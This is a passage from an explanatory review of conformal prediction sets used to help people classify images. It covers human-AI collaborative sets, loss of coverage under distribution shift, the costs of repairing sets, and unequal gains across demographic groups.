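Whether to withhold very long sets depends on how well people recognize the images on their own. Withholding these sets would do little harm on the hard distorted images in the labeling experiment, but in Cresswell and colleagues' trial it would remove help on the items where people most needed it. A developer would need to check people's unaided accuracy before using such a rule.

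### Sets that a person and an AI build together

Withholding a set protects people's own answers but gives up the classifier's help. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep both. The person first proposes a set of labels, then the AI removes unlikely ones and adds likely ones that the person missed.

If the person's set contains the right label, the AI may remove it with a probability of at most ε. If the set lacks the right label, the AI must add it with a probability of at least 1−δ. The researchers prove that the smallest sets that meet both limits use one threshold for labels the person proposed and another for the rest.

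For example, the AI might keep a proposed label that scores at least 0.05 but add a new one only if it scores at least 0.40. A person proposes "husky" and "wolf" for a blurred photograph. The classifier gives "malamute" 0.50, "fox" 0.25, "husky" 0.20 and "wolf" 0.02. The finished set is {husky, malamute}. "Fox" is left out even though it scores higher than "husky", because the person didn't propose it and its score is below 0.40.

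The developer calibrates one threshold on examples where the person's set contained the right label and the other on examples where it did not. Noorani and colleagues report that, on images, medical text and numerical predictions, joint sets had higher coverage, fewer labels or both compared with sets from the person or the AI alone. These results describe the sets, so they don't show whether people make better decisions with them.

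*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* extends the method to a conversation. In its experiment, 50 participants each did 20 trials in which they estimated how many shapes of one kind, such as stars, were in a cluttered picture. They saw the picture for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, analyzed a noisy copy of the picture and offered a set of numbers. Participants then saw the picture again for half a second and revised their range. The AI updated its set, and participants gave a final answer.

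In one version of the AI, participants who began with the right number in their range abandoned it 5.1% of the time, but 35.3% of the time when the AI's set left it out. In another version, participants who began without the right number found it 35.8% of the time when the AI's set included it and 6.4% when it did not.

Some of these differences may come from the pictures, since the AI probably missed the right number more often in confusing pictures, where participants would also have been less sure of themselves. But the researchers assigned people to the versions at random, and the differences between versions followed the same pattern. People abandoned right answers more often when the limit on harm rose from 5% to 30%, and the stricter limit on missed answers had the benefit described earlier. The experiment had no group that worked alone or with an ordinary prediction set, so it can't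 show whether building the set together is better than either.

The method adjusts its thresholds after each task, so both kinds of error stay close to their limits over time, even if the tasks or people's behavior change. This could make it useful for unfamiliar inputs, but only where someone soon learns the right answers.

### Which explanation each change favors

People did better with forced choice, which favors the version of the trust explanation in which they judge the classifier badly. If coverage were all that mattered, forced choice could only have lowered accuracy, because it rules out correct answers outside the set. And if people could tell when a set was unreliable, being free to leave it should have helped them. Forced choice may also have helped because people no longer had to consider all 16 labels.

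The results for sets built to improve human accuracy favor the search explanation, except that how tempting the wrong labels are seems to matter more than how many there are. Most of the evidence about tempting labels comes from simulations, while the evidence that people do better with a well-chosen coverage level comes from people's actual answers.

The deferral results favor the search explanation for the 12 photographs where both groups saw the right label. For the three photographs where the ordinary set omitted that label, the results fit the idea that people trust a list too much and stop looking for the answer themselves.

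The shape-counting experiment most clearly supports the coverage explanation, because people arrived at the right answer far more often when the AI's set contained it. It also supports the trust explanation, because people gave up answers they already had when the set didn't include those answers.

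## What happens when the set misses the right answer

In the labeling experiment, the prediction sets contained the right label for 38 of the 40 distorted photographs. About 45 people who were shown the sets labeled each photograph, so only about 90 answers were given with a set that omitted the right label. That is too few to show what people do in this situation. In the full collection of distorted images, sets omitted the right label much more often.

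### How far coverage fell

Zhang and colleagues built their sets for 95% coverage and measured how often the sets contained the right label under each distortion. The last two columns of the table come from their counts of one-label sets. The final column also relies on the earlier assumption that a single label is right for easy images and wrong for hard ones.

| Images | Top label right | Right label in set | Images with a one-label set | One-label sets that are wrong |
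|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 82% | 96% | 56% | 4% |
| Defocus blur | 52% | 91% | 20% | 7% |
| Snow | 51% | 86% | 23% | 12% |
| Frost | 43% | 76% | 16% | 26% |
| Zoom blur | 38% | 73% | 15% | 20% |
| Glass blur | 29% | 72% | 10% | 20% |

Coverage fell much less than the top label's accuracy. Glass blur lowered accuracy by 53 points and coverage by 24. Still, a developer who expected the sets to miss the right answer one time in 20 would have seen them miss it more than one time in four under glass blur. The ten distortions that the researchers left out of the experiment lowered coverage less. Coverage was 95% after changes in brightness or contrast, 89% with three kinds of noise, and never below 84%.

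### Uncertain errors and confident errors

Sets tend to get longer when a classifier is wrong and unsure, but when it is confident, they can be short and leave out the right answer. The threshold can't prevent confident errors because the developer chose it using clean images, where a label with a very high score was nearly always right.

The simple conformal score can produce a short set even when the classifier's uncertainty is high. Suppose an image is so blurred that the classifier gives each of 100 labels a softmax score of 0.01. Adaptive Prediction Sets with a threshold of 0.97 would show 97 of them. The simple score's set would be empty, because none of the labels would reach its earlier cut-off of 0.08. That cut-off limits every set to 12 labels, since 13 scores of at least 0.08 would add up to more than 1.

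*Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports short sets of this kind on several collections of unfamiliar images. The experiments used the simple score, a 90% coverage target and an older network, ResNet-50. Coverage was 81% on newly collected photographs of the same objects, 50% on drawings, sculptures and other depictions, and 3% on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that a similar network had misclassified. The sets averaged 2.5 labels on the new photographs and 3.4 on each of the other two collections, so their length barely indicated how far coverage had fallen.

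Coverage can differ widely under the same kind of distortion. The strongest contrast change cut coverage to 9% for Kasa and colleagues' network, while Zhang and colleagues' sets kept 95% coverage under contrast changes. The studies used different networks and conformal scores, and perhaps different strengths of distortion, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, only about 3% of wrong top labels were alone in their sets under defocus blur and glass blur, compared with 7% under frost and 12% on undistorted images. The figure may be higher for frost than for blur because frost adds sharp patterns that the classifier can misclassify as an object. Distortion generally made the classifier less confident when it was wrong, which helps explain why the sets kept as much coverage as they did.

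Long sets can also miss the right label. One-label sets account for more than half of the misses on undistorted images but only about one in eight on distorted ones. When a longer set misses, the right label usually ranked too low to be included, and RAPS makes this more likely by penalizing low-ranked labels. The set's length then suggests to the person that the classifier is unsure, but they also have dozens of wrong labels to read.

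Some distribution shifts make prediction sets short, wrong or even empty. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved a classifier of human actions to recordings from a different dataset. Coverage fell to 50%, below the 90% target, and the average set had 0.72 labels, so at least 28% of the sets were empty. For one of the five actions, the sets never contained the right label.

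Heavy dependence on a few features may also be a warning sign. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of the COVID-19 period, compared 16 classification tasks, half of them from supply chains. Coverage fell more where a model's predictions depended on fewer features, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Coverage can fail even when every image looks familiar. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports that sets for skin images included the right label more often than promised for common moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. A clinic that saw more melanoma would get lower coverage from the same classifier. Coverage also fell below its target on tissue images when the researchers changed only how common each label was.

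### The price of restoring coverage

A developer can try to repair the sets using new images without labels. Kasa and colleagues used entropy to measure the network's uncertainty on such images, then multiplied all its softmax scores by a factor that grew with that uncertainty, so more labels passed the cut-off. They also adjusted the network to make it less uncertain. Coverage rose to 91% on the new photographs, with 8.7 labels per set, and to 80% on the drawings and other depictions, with 16.1 labels per set. On ImageNet-A it reached only 30%. Because the repair depends on the network's own uncertainty, it can do little about errors that the network makes confidently.

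In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) instead calibrated on the classifier's own guesses about the new images. This also reduced the loss of coverage but made the sets larger.

If someone reveals the right answer after each prediction, the threshold can adjust each time. When Kasa and colleagues gradually increased the severity of random distortions, unadjusted sets had 59% coverage and 3.1 labels on average. Four methods that learned from each answer reached 90% coverage, but their sets averaged between 101 and 417 labels. The repair that doesn't use right answers reached 88% with an average of 22 labels. In the COVID-19 study, a similar adjustment regained 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst supply-chain tasks. On one of these tasks, the sets grew to include at least 74% of the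 459 possible labels.

RAPS alone did not reliably reduce the loss of coverage in that study. It cut the loss from 73.5 points to 10.4 on one task but increased it from 60.4 to 67.8 on another.

Han and colleagues prove a basic limit on repairs made without labels. Suppose a classifier gives "fox" a low score on some of the new images. Those images might contain no foxes, or many foxes that the classifier fails to recognize. A method that uses only the unlabeled images has to treat both cases alike, because the images are the same. Adding "fox" to the sets makes them needlessly large in the first case, and leaving it out misses foxes in the second. The proof allows the relation between images and labels to change in any way, so it doesn't rule out repairs for more limited shifts, such as blur that leaves the correct labels unchanged.

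New labels remove this ambiguity, and the number needed depends on the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumor classifier on tissue images from three clinics and tested it on images from two others. Coverage was too low at first, but recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it.

Much smaller samples are risky because a hospital that calibrates only once is stuck with whatever coverage its sample happens to give. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) found that, with a 90% target and no shift, 19% of calibrations on ten images gave less than 85% coverage. None of the calibrations on 200 images did.

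Covering every label separately costs far more. In Han and colleagues' method, the number of new examples needed per label before every label can have a usable threshold is

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

where $K$ is the number of labels, $\alpha$ is the error rate and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 60 labels, 90% coverage and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 74 examples per label, or 4,440 in total. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels and a 95% target, it would be 207 per label, or 207,000 in total. Even then the sets are long at first. With 79 examples per label in the 60-label task, they were 4.4 times as large as sets from ordinary recalibration on the same examples, which offers a weaker guarantee.

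Without such a guarantee, coverage can be high on average but very low for some kinds of object. When Han and colleagues moved a classifier from clip art to photographs, average coverage was 98%, but coverage for one kind of object was 19%.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, found a similar problem after recalibration. They used a mixture of tissue images, 90% from a familiar hospital and 10% from another. Standard sets recalibrated on this mixture contained the right answer 90% of the time overall, but less often on images where the classifier was unreliable. The researchers then used some of their 200 to 2,000 new labeled images to train a second model to predict when the classifier would be wrong. Sets built with these predictions contained the right answer more often on the images where the classifier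 was unreliable, and their average size stayed about the same.

### One label without a guarantee

Mehrtens and colleagues criticize studies that keep only the one-answer sets and treat them as especially accurate. They describe a test with two possible answers and 90% coverage. In one version, 80% of sets contain only the correct answer, 10% contain only the wrong answer and 10% contain both. In the other, 90% contain both answers and 10% contain only the wrong one. Both versions meet the coverage guarantee, but one-answer sets are right 89% of the time in the first and never in the second.

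If a share $f$ of inputs gets a one-label set, and every miss falls on one of those inputs, the accuracy of the single labels is

$$\max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{\alpha}{f}\right\}$$

When a fraction $f$ of images get a single label, the coverage guarantee allows the accuracy of those labels to be as low as $1 - \alpha/f$. On the undistorted test images, where $f$ was 0.56 and $\alpha$ was 0.05, that minimum was 91%. Under glass blur, only 10% of images got a single label, so half of those labels could have been wrong even if coverage had stayed at 95%.

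In practice, single labels are often more accurate than this, as they were under glass blur. Mehrtens and colleagues explain that this comes from the network's own ability to tell sure cases from unsure ones, which conformal prediction neither creates nor controls. For developers who want reliable single answers, they recommend selective classification. This method shows the top label only if its score is above a cut-off $\lambda$, chosen on labeled data so that, with high probability,

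$$P(\text{top label is right} \mid \text{its score} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This guarantee does concern the labels that people see. But it also depends on the labeled data resembling new inputs, so it would also fail if frost made the classifier confidently wrong.

### Reading an average as a promise about one case

A person looking at a photograph wants to know whether the set on the screen contains the right answer, and can easily mistake the average coverage rate for the probability that it does. Hullman and colleagues compare this to a familiar misreading of confidence intervals, in which people take "95%" as the chance that a particular interval contains the true value. Even researchers often misinterpret confidence intervals.

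The mistake does more harm when coverage has fallen. Suppose someone recognizes a fox through frost, but the set contains "coyote" and not "fox". Before seeing the set, they gave "fox" nearly all the probability they assigned to labels outside it, and "coyote" a fifth of the probability they assigned to labels inside it. If they assume the set has a 95% chance of containing the right answer, the verification formula described earlier lowers "fox" to about 0.05 and gives "coyote" 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so they switch to the wrong answer. If they knew that coverage under frost was 76%, "fox" would get about 0.24 and "coyote" about 0.15, and they would keep the right answer.

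No experiment has shown how often this happens with prediction sets. Cresswell and colleagues told participants the coverage rate, but actual coverage stayed close to it.

### Unequal gains across groups

An average can also hide differences between groups of people. For their follow-up, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell and colleagues recruited 600 people for three tasks:

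- naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with 20 possible labels and groups by age
- naming a person's occupation from a short biography, with ten labels and groups by gender
- naming the emotion in an actor's voice, with eight labels and groups by gender

In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 had ordinary conformal sets, 50 had sets calibrated separately for each group to equalize coverage, and 50 had sets built to reach a chosen average length. Everyone did 20 practice trials and 50 test trials, saw the right answer after each one, and could choose any label. All the sets had about 90% coverage, and people who had them saw the expected coverage rate.

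The table gives odds ratios relative to working without help. A ratio of 1.34 means the odds of a right answer were 34% higher, which would raise someone's accuracy from 60% to about 67%.

| Task and group | Ordinary sets | Equal-coverage sets |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs, middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs, older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
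| Biographies, women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices, women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices, men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Ordinary sets helped some groups more than others with photographs and biographies, and helped both groups about equally with voices. Equal coverage widened the gap in all three tasks, raising the ratio between the most and least helped groups from 1.26 to 1.51 for photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 for biographies and from 1.01 to 1.28 for voices. With equal coverage, people did slightly worse on photographs of older people than they did without help, although this drop was not statistically significant.

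Cresswell and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the sets. When a classifier is less accurate for a group, its ordinary sets miss the right label more often for that group. Raising that group's coverage requires adding labels, while the easier group can reach the target with fewer. In the photograph task, equalizing coverage cut the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 points to 2.6, but increased the largest gap in average length from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Short sets are easier to use, so the group that already did well gained most.

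Across the nine combinations of task and set type, unequal gains were associated with differences in set length and in the share of one-label sets, but not clearly with differences in coverage. The researchers therefore recommend equalizing set length rather than coverage. One of their results fits this advice poorly. In the biography task, the sets built for a chosen average length differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, but the ratio between the groups' gains was 1.34, as large as with equal coverage.

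The trial also gives reason for caution about repairing sets for unfamiliar inputs by adding labels, because blurred photographs resemble a hard group. Ten more points of coverage would add about three points of accuracy, by the earlier estimates for hard distorted images with shorter sets. That gain would disappear if the extra labels made people three or four points less likely to pick the right label when the set contained it.

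### The missing experiment

Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that reduces coverage by different amounts. No such experiment seems to be on arXiv, where researchers in this field usually post their papers, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The deferral and shape-counting studies described earlier come closest, but neither showed people the same picture with and without the right answer in the set.

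In a direct test, some people would see a photograph with a set that contains the right label. Others would see the same photograph and set, but with a wrong label replacing the right one, so that the set's length stayed the same. The researchers could then vary how often the right label was missing.

If coverage explains the sets' advantage, people's accuracy should fall steadily as sets miss the right answer more often. For photographs like the hard, distorted ones that had shorter sets, the earlier estimates imply a loss of about three percentage points of accuracy for every ten-point drop in coverage. People would do no better with the set than with the experiment's Top-10 list once coverage fell to about 62%, but they would still do better than with no display until it fell to about 21%.

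The forecast is worse for photographs that half of people recognize unaided, like those with longer sets. Coverage is an estimated 71% across all hard distorted images. At that rate, if people find the right label 25% of the time when the set omits it, as they seem to have done with the Top-10 lists, people with the set would be right about 46% of the time, compared with 52% for people with no display. The sets could therefore lower accuracy in ordinary use even though they did not in the experiment.

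If the search explanation is right, the effect of a miss should depend on which wrong labels the set contains. Someone who is trying to identify a fox and settles for the first plausible label is more likely to accept "coyote" than "teapot". People who find no good match would also have to read the whole list, so a miss should slow them down more when the set is long.

If people trust shorter sets more, they should be more willing to choose a label outside a long set, and a short set that misses the right label should cause the most errors. The labeling results cast some doubt on this, since people found the right label more often when shown one wrong label than when shown ten. Zhang and colleagues expect people to choose from a set less often when it is less likely to contain the right label. People would have to notice the misses to do this, so it should happen more when they see the right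 answer after each trial, and less when they are still told that the set has a 95% chance of containing it.

If the pattern depends mainly on which images and displays researchers choose, a fixed list with the same average length and coverage should do as well as the set at every level. The set's lead over a Top-10 list should also shrink when researchers pick distorted photographs at random, even before they remove any correct labels.
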